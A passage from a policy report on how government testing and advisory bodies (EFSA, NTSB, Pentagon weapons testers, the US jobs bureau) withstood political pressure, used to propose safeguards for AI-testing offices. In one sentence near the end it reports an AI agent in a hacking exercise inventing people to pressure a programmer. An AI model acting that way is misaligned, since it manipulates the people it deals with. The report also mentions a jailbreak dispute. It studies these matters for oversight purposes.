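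The member states voted twice in autumn 2023 on renewing glyphosate's approval, and neither vote produced the required majority for or against. France, Germany and Italy abstained in the second vote. The Commission then had to decide, and it renewed the approval until December 15, 2033, relying heavily on EFSA's finding. Separating assessment from management was meant to leave political decisions to politicians, but when they abstain, the decision rests largely on the assessor's finding.

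The Commission also extended the previous approval, which was due to expire in December 2022, by a year to give EFSA time to finish its assessment. On November 19, 2025, the General Court ruled in three cases, one of them about glyphosate, that the Commission may not grant such extensions automatically or systematically (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Plant protection products*, 2025). Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, supported the Commission in the glyphosate case (General Court, *Aurelia Stiftung v European Commission*, 2025).

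The winner, the German bee-protection foundation Aurelia Stiftung, sued again in September 2026. According to its *Glyphosat* (2026), the Commission refuses to re-examine the extension on the grounds that the later ten-year renewal has made it irrelevant. Other groups have challenged that renewal. One of them, Agir pour l'Environnement, reported in *Glyphosate : une décision juridique portée disparue ?* (2026) that the court heard its case in April and had not ruled by October 30.

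### A new rat study and a retracted review

In June 2025 Italy's Ramazzini Institute published a study of rats exposed to glyphosate starting before birth. It reported more tumours of several kinds, including leukaemia, even at doses the EU considers safe. Bayer disputed the methods. BfR thought the study was hard to compare with earlier ones and wanted the raw data. The Commission asked ECHA and EFSA to examine it, and a spokesperson promised to "act immediately to amend or withdraw the approval" if they found that glyphosate no longer met the criteria (EHN, *Glyphosate safety faces renewed scrutiny after rat cancer study*).

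The agencies questioned the study's authors in December 2025 and published the exchange with EFSA's minutes, *1st Working Group meeting on Global Glyphosate Study* (2026). Outsiders can use the answers to challenge specific methods. The pathologists knew which rats had received glyphosate, and they diagnosed leukaemia from the appearance of tissue, without blood tests. The institute replied that both choices were consistent with guidance from the US National Toxicology Program, and that pathologists need to compare dosed animals with undosed ones. Like industry, the institute also sought confidentiality, asking the agencies not to release some of its unpublished data on earlier control animals.

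On September 8, 2026, ECHA's committee concluded that the study did not change its view. Henderson's *EU Reaffirms Stance That Glyphosate is Not Carcinogenic After Considering New Data* reports that the official explanation was to follow "within a few months". Announcing the verdict first gives critics months to reject it without having to answer its reasons. EFSA does not appear to have published its own statement on the study by early December.

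A journal retracted one of the best-known papers in glyphosate's favour, in which Williams, Kroes and Munro had concluded in 2000 that Roundup posed no health risk to humans. Emails released in American lawsuits in 2017 suggested that Monsanto employees had secretly written parts of the paper. The retraction notice, quoted by Nestle (2026), cited uncertainty about which parts they wrote and possible undisclosed payments to the authors. The researchers who requested the retraction said in Science Media Centre's *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years* that nobody had asked for it before July 2025, and that a similar review from 2013 has not been retracted.

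The retraction does not show that glyphosate causes cancer. EFSA said in 2017 that ghostwriting would not affect its conclusion, because it had assessed the underlying studies and not just the reviews that summarised them. But many of those studies came from companies too, so EFSA's answer is convincing only to people who trust the studies or can inspect them. The EPA said it had considered more than 6,000 studies and would not use the paper in its next assessment (The New Lede, *Citing "serious ethical concerns," journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study*, 2025). Some toxicologists, several of whom work for consultancies or companies, want the journal to reverse its decision (Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*).

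### Whether openness changed anyone's mind

The 2023 renewal is a poor test of the transparency law, because the companies applied before it took effect and the duty to register studies did not cover them. They did put their dossier online, but groups that opposed glyphosate before the reform still oppose it. PAN Europe went to court in December 2024, arguing that the EU had renewed glyphosate despite significant gaps in knowledge and had favoured industry-funded studies (Agence Europe, *Opposed to re-approval of glyphosate, PAN Europe is bringing case*, 2024).

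Critics' complaints have changed somewhat, though. In 2015 they could say that EFSA relied on studies nobody else could read. Other scientists can now check those studies, and critics argue more about how much weight to give them. Campaigners are also a poor guide to public opinion, since a group that wants a ban will probably sue over any renewal, however open the assessment. Finding out whether the reform raised trust more widely would require asking the general public the same questions before and after 2021, and separating the reform's effect from that of the pandemic and food scares.

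Assessments may become rarer. On September 30, 2026, member states backed a compromise that would lengthen approval periods for pesticides, according to PAN Europe's *EU Member States back weakening of pesticide safety* (2026). Longer approvals would free EFSA's staff from repeating routine reviews. They would also give outsiders fewer chances to see a company's new studies, because EFSA publishes those only when the company applies.

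## Crash investigators, weapons testers and statisticians: legal protection under pressure

EFSA's opponents could take it to court, but no politician could fire its director. In the United States, since May 2025, the Trump administration has dismissed two members of the board that investigates transport accidents, halved the office that checks weapons tests, and fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Each body had a different main safeguard. The accident board had a right to an answer, the weapons testers could report directly to Congress, and the statisticians had strict publication rules.

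### The accident board and the 90-day reply

Congress set up the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in 1967, at the same time as the Department of Transportation. The board reached its own conclusions but depended on the department for money and office services. It also had to judge the department's aviation regulator, the FAA, because a bad part that the FAA approved could have caused a crash.

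In 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 over Ontario. The crew landed safely, and the National Transportation Safety Board recommended changes to the door and the cabin floor. The FAA left the repair to a voluntary programme run by the manufacturer. In March 1974 the same kind of door failed on another DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people on board died. Later that year Congress passed the Independent Safety Board Act, which took the board out of the Department of Transportation. Congress declared in the act that no agency could investigate properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" from every other.

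Independence alone would not have fixed the door, since the FAA could have ignored an independent board too. But the act also requires the transportation secretary to answer each recommendation in writing within 90 days and state whether the department will adopt all, part or none of it. The secretary must give a timetable for anything the department adopts and detailed reasons for anything it refuses, and the public can read both.

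The US National Transportation Safety Board can't fine a company or ground a plane, and the law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, so companies have less reason to fight its investigators. Like AI testers, the investigators need the manufacturer's engineers, who help establish the facts but take no part in the analysis. Unlike Britain's AI institute, the board can issue subpoenas. It can also punish a manufacturer that breaks its rules. In June 2024 it stopped giving Boeing information about its inquiry into a 737 MAX door panel because the company had shared unreleased details with reporters.

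The board says it has issued more than 15,000 recommendations and that the recipients have adopted over 80% of them. That percentage counts a new paragraph in a training manual the same as an expensive new rule, and it includes recommendations that took many years to adopt. Investigators also know roughly what the FAA will accept, which may influence what they recommend.

### A dispute over cockpit displays

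One of the board's longest disagreements with the FAA is about ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their positions. The FAA requires aircraft in busy airspace to carry the transmitter, ADS-B Out. The board also wants them to carry ADS-B In, which shows pilots the traffic around them, and has recommended this 17 times since 2006. Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, gave that count at a hearing described in Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*.

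After two sightseeing planes collided in Alaska in 2019, the board asked the FAA to require both halves of the system on commuter and charter flights. The Air Current reports that the FAA agreed such systems contribute to safety but preferred to encourage voluntary use. The board called this insufficient, and almost a year and a half later the FAA replied that its existing requirements were adequate.

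In January 2025 an American Airlines regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Neither aircraft had a full ADS-B In installation. Homendy said ADS-B In could have alerted the jet's pilots 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before. In its final report a year later, the board made 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA.

The FAA's replies appeared on May 18, 2026, the last day of the 90-day window. On ADS-B In, it promised to "initiate rulemaking" on equipment and added that Congress might affect the timing. It answered many other recommendations by saying it was reviewing or evaluating them, which is not one of the three answers the law provides for. In September the board rated 11 of the 33 replies "unacceptable" (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*).

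The FAA had acted on other points. It told The Air Current that it had fully addressed seven recommendations and planned to address more than half by the end of 2027. It also stopped letting helicopters and planes in most controlled airspace rely on pilots seeing each other to stay apart. It can fairly argue that the regulator, not the investigators, should weigh the cost of equipping thousands of aircraft.

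The duty to reply made the FAA commit itself in writing, which gave the board something specific to reject, but it could not force a decision. Homendy therefore appealed to Congress, complaining in July that the country was "no closer today" to addressing many of the serious safety gaps, as quoted in WTOP's *NTSB chair urges Congress to implement safety recommendations* (2026). Support from Congress was also uncertain. The board had warned in February that a House bill would leave out many of its recommendations, including the one on ADS-B In (NTSB (2026)).

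### Dismissals from the accident board

The board's five members serve five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. By law the president can dismiss a member only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In May 2025 Trump dismissed the vice chair, Alvin Brown, whose term ran until the end of 2026. Senators complained in a letter that the president had given no justification (Office of Senator Warner, 2025).

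Brown sued and later added a claim of racial discrimination. The administration replied that the restriction on dismissals was unconstitutional, Fortune (2025) reported. A judge paused that part of the case until the Supreme Court ruled in a similar one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Fired Black Board Members Push for Constitutional Accountability*. Epstein's *Another NTSB Board Member Prematurely Dismissed* (2026) notes that the Senate meanwhile confirmed someone else to serve the rest of Brown's term.

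In March 2026 the White House dismissed another NTSB member, Todd Inman, citing alleged misconduct involving alcohol. Inman called the dismissal a "political hit job" (Funk, 2026, *Trump fires NTSB member who calls it a ‘political hit job’*).

The legal protection did little for Brown in practice, because the lawsuit could easily outlast the term in dispute. The board was still willing to criticise six months after Inman left, when it publicly told an agency of the same administration that a third of the agency's answers were unacceptable. The dismissals may have made members more cautious in ways outsiders can't see, but those ratings show no sign of it.

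### The Pentagon's weapons testers

The US armed services test their own weapons, which gives the people who want a weapon some control over the evidence about it. By the early 1980s Congress had seen the M16 rifle malfunction in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun, the Sergeant York, fail its tests. In 1983 Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office approves the plans for realistic tests, monitors the tests and writes its own assessment.

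The director reports to the defense secretary and to Congress, and no other official may edit the reports before they arrive. A major weapon can't go into full production until the director has reported on whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon works. The secretary can still buy a weapon that the director calls ineffective, but Congress will know about the director's finding.

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), said a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. Hegseth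 expected to save $300 million a year. Cutting about 50 salaries would save far less than that, so most of the saving presumably had to come from ending the office's contracts for outside analysts.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the results in its report *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The totals below are sums of the report's figures for authorised civilian posts.

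| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **89** | **30** | **45** |

Two Democrats in Congress, Elizabeth Warren and Donald Norcross, gave a higher starting figure of 126 authorised posts in an August 2026 letter (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Both counts fall to 30. The office has since regained some posts but was still about half its former size in January.

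Former officials disagreed about how much the staff cut mattered. Some told Defense One that the office's second opinions might get worse without making weapons less safe (*Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office*, 2025). Others feared the loss of an "honest broker", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*.

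Critics also questioned the motive for the cuts. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, called it "suspicious" that officials had gutted the office before asking for a huge increase in spending. Murphy pointed to Golden Dome, a planned missile defence system, and predicted that its interceptors would do badly in realistic tests (Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026)). Murphy was guessing at the motive, and a wish to save money and field weapons sooner would also explain the order. But Warren and Norcross wrote that a year later the Pentagon had still given Congress no analysis justifying the cuts.

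### What the weapons testers can still do

The number of weapons programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. The office says it reviewed the list against set criteria, merged some entries and removed others. Lawmakers were suspicious of the way it made these changes. In August 2025 the Pentagon sent Senator Warren a list of 251 programmes, and two days later the office's website showed a list, dated late July, with 94 fewer (Office of Senator Warren (2025)).

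Staff told GAO that they now covered more programmes, some in fields they didn't know, and that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented faults. Staff have an interest in saying so, but few other people would know. Stopping work on a contract also disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months, because a contractor managed the data. As of February 2026, the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on a fast-track route for new weapons, and staff feared that the services might use this route to avoid realistic tests.

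The effect on testing AI is harder to measure. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says quantifying the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems requires specialists in software integration and data analytics, and that cyber test teams need more expertise in AI-based attack and defence. It also says the office plans to study which skills are in short supply after the recent cuts to the testing workforce. It gives no count of AI-enabled weapons that went without a proper test. An office that has lost half its civilian posts will probably struggle to hire for a new speciality, especially one in which private companies pay so well.

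The same report shows that the office could still give unfavorable verdicts. Of the 11 systems whose effectiveness it could judge, it called only four effective, compared with 89 out of 167 (53%) over the previous nine years. The office hasn't necessarily become stricter, since at the old rate a result of four or fewer out of 11 would happen by chance about one time in five. In ten of its 28 system reports, it lacked the data for a full assessment. The reporting year ended only four months after Hegseth's order, so these figures are weak evidence of the order's long-term effect.

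By July 31, 2026, the office had removed all its annual reports from its public website. Readers now need a Defense Department access card to see them. An official said adversaries could use AI to piece together American weaknesses in detail from the reports. That is a reasonable worry about future reports but a weak reason to hide old ones, which any interested government could have downloaded years ago. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, has put copies online (POGO).

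The director still reports directly to Congress, and none of these accounts says that anyone rewrote a finding. Hegseth had no need to rewrite findings, because a smaller office produces fewer of them. Congress responded in its defence act for 2026 by requiring the secretary to request enough money for the director to do the job. Warren and Norcross say the Pentagon is not meeting that requirement.

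### A jobs report and a dismissal

On the morning of August 1, 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), part of the Labor Department, reported that employers had added 73,000 jobs in July. It also lowered its figure for May from 144,000 to 19,000 and its figure for June from 147,000 to 14,000, a combined reduction of 258,000. That afternoon President Trump ordered the dismissal of the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer. He said, without offering evidence, that the numbers were "rigged".

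The bureau revises every month's figure because it publishes before all the survey responses arrive. It surveys about 120,000 businesses and government agencies, and many report late. Suppose 65 of 100 equal-sized employers reply on time and each has added one job. The best early estimate for all 100 is 100 new jobs. If the other 35 then report that each has lost a job, the estimate falls by 70%, to 65 − 35 = 30, although nobody made a mistake.

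The bureau publishes two such revisions, one in each of the following two months. Once a year it also checks its figures against unemployment insurance tax records, which cover nearly all jobs. It could avoid most revisions by waiting, but the central bank and investors want an early number even if it is rough.

The bureau is estimating the monthly change in a total of about 160 million jobs, so a revision of 125,000 for one month is less than 0.1% of the total. That revision is large compared with the first estimate of 144,000, but the bureau's margin of error for the monthly change is roughly 130,000 either way.

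The administration had a point about data quality. These revisions were unusually large, and fewer employers answer the survey than before the pandemic. A president could reasonably demand a plan to improve it. But firing the commissioner was an odd response, because career staff compile the figures and, according to former commissioners, the head of the bureau sees them only when they are final. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same job in his first term, called the dismissal "totally groundless".

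### The release rules

The bureau's best protection was a set of 1985 rules from the White House budget office on how agencies publish important economic figures. The bureau fixes its release dates long in advance, so politicians can't delay a bad report until after an election unnoticed. The president's economic advisers get the figures the evening before, too late to argue about them. Other officials may not comment until after the release.

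These rules worked on August 1. The bureau published the weak figures on time, and the dismissal couldn't retract them. The rules also worked afterwards, under a career official. On September 5 the bureau reported just 22,000 new jobs for August and revised June again, to a loss of 13,000. Four days later the preliminary check against tax records suggested that employers had about 911,000 fewer jobs in March 2025 than the bureau had estimated, so McEntarfer's figures had, if anything, made the economy look too strong.

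But the rules depend on the White House following them. On the evening of January 8, 2026, Trump posted a chart that drew on a jobs report due the next morning. The disclosure, which the White House called inadvertent, didn't change the figures, but it could have given some traders an advantage.

The Senate was another check. Trump's first choice to replace McEntarfer was E.J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation who had suggested suspending the monthly jobs report. The White House withdrew the nomination at the end of September 2025, after some Republican senators expressed doubts. In January 2026 Trump nominated Brett Matsumoto, an economist at the bureau.

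### Whether people still trust the figures

The evidence on trust is thin. Surveys reported by the American Statistical Association found that the share of adults who trust federal statistics fell from a little under 60% in June 2025 to just over half in September. The timing is consistent with an effect of the dismissal, but a drop of this size isn't far outside sampling error. The president had also spent part of that summer telling people that the figures were false, and respondents may have lost trust either because they believed him or because they didn't.

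Professional users are probably a better guide. Investors still trade on the jobs report within seconds of its release, and the Federal Reserve uses it too. They can compare it with private payroll data and state tax records, which would expose a large falsehood within months. Outsiders have no comparable data for checking findings about an unreleased AI model.

### What the Supreme Court decided about dismissals

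McEntarfer had little chance of getting the job back in court. The law gives the commissioner a four-year term "unless sooner removed" and lists no grounds that a president must prove. Members of the accident board had much stronger protection on paper, of a kind the Supreme Court allowed in 1935. Its ruling in *Humphrey's Executor* let Congress restrict the president's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices.

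On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court overruled that decision six to three. Trump had dismissed an FTC commissioner, Rebecca Slaughter, without citing any of the grounds for removal in the law. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove the people who exercise it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the majority counted writing binding regulations, judging cases within the agency and suing in federal court as executive power. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, writing that the ruling unsettled more than a century of law and left lower courts with many unanswered questions.

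On the same day, the Court kept the protection for governors of the Federal Reserve because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition". In that case, *Trump v. Cook*, it ruled that the administration had not given a governor a chance to answer the charges against her (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*).

The decision probably ends protection from dismissal for members of most boards that regulate companies. Its effect on bodies that only investigate or test is less clear. Roberts wrote that "not all offices created by Congress necessarily come with executive power", but his examples were the courts and the Federal Reserve (Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026)). The accident board would say that it only makes recommendations. The government could reply that the board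 also hears appeals from pilots who have lost their licences, which looks like judging cases. An office that only tested AI models and published the results would have a better argument, but no court has yet accepted it.

The Court also left open whether Congress can protect officials whom a department head appoints. Older decisions allowed this for some officials with limited duties. If Congress gave the head of CAISI a fixed term with a restriction on dismissal, and left the appointment to the Commerce secretary, the restriction might survive in court. It would at least have given the director who lost the job in April 2026 after four days grounds to sue. A fixed term alone, like McEntarfer's, only makes an early removal more noticeable.

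### What Congress can still do

Congress can require the president to explain a dismissal. For example, the president may remove the Pentagon's testing director at any time but must tell both houses of Congress why. Congress can also set procedures for agencies. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general rules about how agencies do their work. A duty to publish on a fixed date or to answer a recommendation within 90 days resembles those rules more than it does a limit on dismissals.

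A quorum rule, which stops a board from acting with too few members, is a riskier tool. It gives the Senate some influence, because a president who wants the board to act needs the Senate to confirm enough members. But a president who wants the accident board to do nothing could dismiss three of its five members and nominate no replacements, leaving it without the three members it needs to act.

Congress could also put a testing office in the legislative branch, where GAO already is. Only Congress can remove GAO's head, who serves a single 15-year term. However, the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. Such an office could therefore test AI models and publish its findings, but another agency would have to order a model off the market.

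## Which safeguards worked, and how they would handle a first disputed result

None of the safeguards in the older cases stopped a determined superior from overruling a result, cutting an office or dismissing its head. Some made the result public or forced the superior to give reasons. In the table, "head" means the person who runs the testers or reviewers.

| Case | Who controls the head | Who controls the money | Who controls publication | Who disputed what | What happened |
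|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI and Fable 5, 2026 | Commerce secretary and White House | Congress and Commerce | Administration officials | Anthropic, the severity of a jailbreak | Models offline for 18 days, no government test published |
| AISI (UK) | Ministers | Ministers | AISI, in practice | No public dispute yet | – |
| EU AI Office | Commission | Commission | Commission | No public dispute yet | Requests for information |
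| New York's AI office | Financial superintendent | Levy on developers | Superintendent | Starts in January 2027 | – |
| Illinois auditors | The audit firm | The developer under audit | The developer | Audits start in 2028 | – |
| AEC and the Fermi reactor, 1956 | Commissioners | Commissioners | Commissioners | Advisers, the evidence of safety | Permit granted, partial meltdown in 1966 |
| FDA and eteplirsen, 2016 | Officials who approve drugs | Congress and industry fees | FDA, by law after approval | Reviewers, the drug's benefit | Drug approved, dissents published |
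| EFSA and glyphosate | Its own board | EU budget | EFSA, by law | WHO's cancer agency, the cancer verdict | Approval renewed to 2033 |
| US accident board and cockpit displays | President and Senate | Congress | The board, by law | FAA, the need for a requirement | FAA promised to start writing a rule |
| Pentagon weapons testers, 2025 | President and Senate | Congress and defense secretary | Director to Congress, Pentagon to the public | No single finding | Staff halved, reports taken offline |
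| US jobs figures, 2025 | President and Senate | Congress | The bureau, on fixed dates | President, the revisions | Commissioner dismissed, figures stood |

Officials in these disputes used their control over things like who could read a letter, how many people an office employed or which reports were published. They seldom altered a measurement. The decision-makers usually had another goal that a careful finding could delay, such as building more reactors or getting weapons sooner.

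The cases differ most in how much outsiders could check. Investors can compare the jobs figures with tax records, and hospitals could read the FDA's reviews, but nobody outside the companies and governments involved could repeat the tests on Fable 5 while it was offline. The cases also include only disputes that became public, so they can't show how often each safeguard works. A minister who quietly accepted or suppressed an unwelcome finding would leave little trace.

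The first row of the table may already be changing. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to a senior Commerce official, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre six months earlier. If so, Cairncross was already helping to run CAISI when, according to Gizmodo, he and other officials told it in June to pause its public reports.

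### Appointments, dismissals and money

A fixed term is supposed to stop a politician from firing someone over a correct but unwelcome number. It did not protect Erika McEntarfer, who was fired in the second year of a four-year term at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, according to the American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025).

The appointment rules did more good. After Republican opposition blocked Trump's first choice, the Senate confirmed the career economist Brett Matsumoto by 51 votes to 47 on August 7, 2026 (Mutikani, 2026). Hours earlier, the bureau had published the largest downward revisions since those that led to McEntarfer's firing, a sign that its staff had not started hiding bad news. Matsumoto has promised that career staff will approve any change of method and announce it in advance. But the bureau went a year without a permanent head, and the Senate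 voted on Matsumoto in one block with dozens of other nominees, so the vote involved little scrutiny of him.

Congress could require Senate consent for CAISI's director too, which the Congressional Research Service thinks the Supreme Court still allows. Protection from dismissal is less secure, and Congress might have to choose between protecting the director and giving the office power over developers. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the majority wrote that an agency uses executive power when it carries out a congressional mandate "against private parties". An office that can compel a company to hand over a model fits that description better than one that relies on the company's agreement. Britain's Parliament faces no such obstacle and could limit the grounds on which ministers may dismiss AISI's director.

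A minister who can't fire the head can still cut the staff. Multi-year funding is the usual remedy, but none of these cases tests it properly. The Pentagon's weapons testing office, DOT&E, kept its legal duties after the 2025 staff cuts, but GAO found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle. According to CBS News, former director Robert Behler doubted that 30 people could produce the annual report, which had filled 498 pages for 2024. DOT&E did deliver the next report in March 2026, so the legal duty to report survived the cuts, but the report had gaps.

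The same problem developed more slowly at the statistics bureau. Mutikani reports that by one estimate more than a third of the bureau's senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026, and that it had stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes for lack of resources.

Guaranteed funding alone would not have protected the weapons testers, because Hegseth cut posts directly. A guarantee for an AI office should therefore cover a minimum number of technical staff as well as funding. The drawback is that the legislature loses its yearly chance to stop paying for bad work. A three-year guarantee might be a fair compromise, since one harsh report could not affect the next budget and a failing office would not be protected for long.

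### Publishing on a fixed date

The safeguard with the best record against suppressed findings is a publication date that officials set before they know the result, as they did for the jobs figures of August 2025. The Atomic Energy Commission and CAISI had no such rule, and superiors could learn what the experts thought before deciding whether to publish.

An AI office can't announce publication dates a year ahead, because it doesn't know when models will arrive. It could promise to publish within 30 days of finishing a test. Publishing could help attackers if the developer hasn't yet fixed a flaw, so the rule needs a short list of permitted redactions, such as prompts that defeat the safeguards, working exploit code and the names of systems that are still vulnerable. The report would still include the number of tasks and attempts, the tools, the score and the conclusion. A security-cleared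 official outside the department should approve the redactions, because the developer and the minister both have reasons to cut too much.

A deadline doesn't ensure that tests take place, or stop officials from later removing reports, as the Pentagon did. A public register could list every completed test, including secret ones. If the office had tested nine models and published reports on six, readers could see that three reports were missing and ask about them.

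### Settling the rules before the result

Once a result is known, each side has a reason to prefer the standard that favours it. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic wrote that governments had "no agreed-upon standard for when to act". It then proposed a scale that would probably have rated Amazon's jailbreak as minor. Officials and Anthropic might both have accepted that scale in May, when neither knew whom it would help.

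Deciding on the method in advance matters as much as deciding on the threshold. The WHO's cancer agency and the EU's reviewers disagreed about glyphosate partly because they interpreted the same animal studies differently. An AI office can follow AISI's practice of writing down its method before it receives the model. It can keep the tasks secret so that developers don't train on them. It can also give a sealed copy to a second body so that nobody can accuse it of changing the tasks later.

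A threshold set in spring may not suit a model released in autumn, and nobody can set one for a danger they haven't thought of. In AISI's July 2026 accident, an agent on a hacking exercise invented people to pressure a programmer. Testers should report such behaviour even if it isn't in the plan, and say clearly that they were not testing for it.

The finding and the decision should also be separate documents, signed by different people. Without separate documents in June 2026, outsiders couldn't tell whether officials disagreed with Anthropic about the danger or mainly distrusted the company to repair it. Writing two documents takes longer, and some choices, such as which tools to give the model, belong partly in both. For those choices, the evaluator can report the result under each option, and the minister can say which one matters and why.

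### A written answer

A duty to reply stops a decision-maker from ignoring a finding. The best model is the rule that gives the US transportation secretary 90 days to answer the accident board. Under the US Code's *Title 49—Transportation § 1135*, the secretary must also report to Congress every year on the airline recommendations that the department has refused or not finished, and explain any missed deadline. A similar yearly report would suit an AI office, because a minister can promise action and then not follow through once people have forgotten.

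The US Department of Transportation has changed its rules for these replies. Its *U.S. Department of Transportation Procedures for Handling National Transportation Safety Board Recommendations* (2026) sets a 30-day limit for replies to urgent recommendations and requires the department's agencies to meet with the board at least quarterly. Agencies must also tell the secretary's policy office about serious disagreements, including those over cost.

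The order is weaker than the statute in how it handles refusals. The statute lets the secretary refuse a recommendation, while the order directs agencies to "identify barriers that prevent adopting the recommendation". An official can describe a barrier without admitting to a refusal, which leaves critics no clear decision to attack. An AI law should require the decision-maker to explicitly accept or refuse a recommendation.

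The duty costs officials some time, but it can't make them act, as the accident board found with cockpit displays.

### Second tests and appeals

A repeat test by a second body can catch an honest mistake and protect a correct result from suspicion. Tax records provide this kind of check on the jobs figures every year. The experiment that made pollution auditors in Gujarat more truthful also included rechecks. CAISI and AISI have already tested a Chinese model together.

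The second body needs its own copy of the model or secure access to it, which gives thieves another target. Its work may also delay a launch. Agreement between the two bodies is weaker evidence if they share tasks or data, as regulators did on glyphosate, so the second body should write some of the tasks itself.

Developers also need protection against false alarms. The order against Fable 5 was the first known US use of export controls of its kind, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic had no technical body to appeal to. A panel of three engineers could provide part of the fact-based process the company wanted by checking for broken tasks, unsuitable tools and scoring errors. AISI, for example, has admitted that some of its task instructions were wrong.

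There is little evidence that appeals work. The FDA's board found faults in how the drug centre had treated its reviewers over eteplirsen, but the approval went ahead. A rich company could also appeal against every finding to gain time, so the panel would need a tight deadline and a limit of one appeal per test. A bigger weakness is that developers will appeal only against harsh findings, so outside researchers with contrary evidence should have the same right to ask for a retest.

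### The dismissal of David Nutt

In October 2009, the British government had to decide how far reviewers and advisers could go in telling the public that a minister was wrong. David Nutt, the chair of its Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, had said in a lecture at King's College London that smoking cannabis created only a "relatively small risk" of psychotic illness, according to Times Higher Education's *Nutt sacked by Home Secretary*. The home secretary, Alan Johnson, told him to step down, writing that he could not "have public confusion between scientific advice and policy". Nutt accepted that the two were distinct but said they clearly overlapped to some degree.

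Johnson had a point, because the public could easily have taken the lecture for the council's official view, and voters had not elected Nutt to set drugs policy. But the dismissal damaged the government's relations with its other advisers. Two members resigned within days, and the council told Johnson that a majority had "serious concerns" about its future, The Independent reported. A group of 28 prominent scientists then endorsed principles that they wanted the government to sign (Corbyn, 2009, *Scientific advisers demand fresh start with Government*).

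The UK government consulted on its own version, and some eminent scientists objected to that too, as the BMJ reported in *Scientists protest against proposals on advisory group membership*. The final *Principles of scientific advice to government* (2010) lets advisers speak publicly about their advice even when it conflicts with policy, as long as they make clear in what capacity they are speaking. Under the principles, ministers should not criticise or reject advice before it is published, and should explain publicly why they depart from it. A minister inclined to reject a committee's advice should normally meet its chair first.

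These rules would have let Nutt give the lecture, but they might not have saved his post, because nothing in them limits a minister's power to dismiss an adviser. An adviser with a complaint takes it to the department's chief scientific adviser and then to the government's, both of whom work for the government. According to UK Parliament's *Report on independent scientific advice to government* (2009), the Commons science committee had wanted the principles in the Ministerial Code as well, which would have made them part of the rules for ministers' conduct. Nutt was unimpressed and told the Science Media Centre that trust was "a two way process" that ministers could not impose by decree.

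The principles have a larger gap for an AI office because they don't apply to civil servants or other government-employed advisers, who have separate codes of conduct. A professor on an outside committee who contradicted a minister about a model could rely on the principles for protection, but a tester at AISI could not. Later guidance, such as the UK government's *Code of practice for scientific advisory committees and councils* (2021), is also about committees.

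AISI could extend the idea to its staff in a limited form. The head of a test team would have the right to attach a dissent to a report, answer technical questions in public and correct a minister who misstates the result. They still could not argue publicly about what the government should do, which meets most of Johnson's objection. A developer could still quote a lone dissenter to discredit a sound finding. People with a right to object may also stay silent when they think the boss has already decided, as most of the eteplirsen team did.

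In the United States, job security for such staff is weakening. The administration plans to move an estimated 50,000 federal employees, mostly those who work on policy, into a category with less protection, Mutikani reports. Erica Groshen, a former head of the statistics bureau, fears that officials will put statisticians in this category. They could do the same to AI testers, on the grounds that test results also affect policy.

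### Staff interests

Advisers' outside ties can sway a close result, or appear to, as with the 2005 vote on Vioxx. If advisers publicly declare their interests before a vote, people can judge whether those ties affected the result.

A ban on hiring AI developers' former employees could leave an office with nobody good enough to do the testing. A more practical rule would keep testers off their former employer's models for a year or two, take them off a company's models as soon as they discuss a job there, and make them sell any shares. Testers could still have old friendships or private hopes of a future job, and a small office might run out of people to assign.

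### An invented result: nine tasks or six

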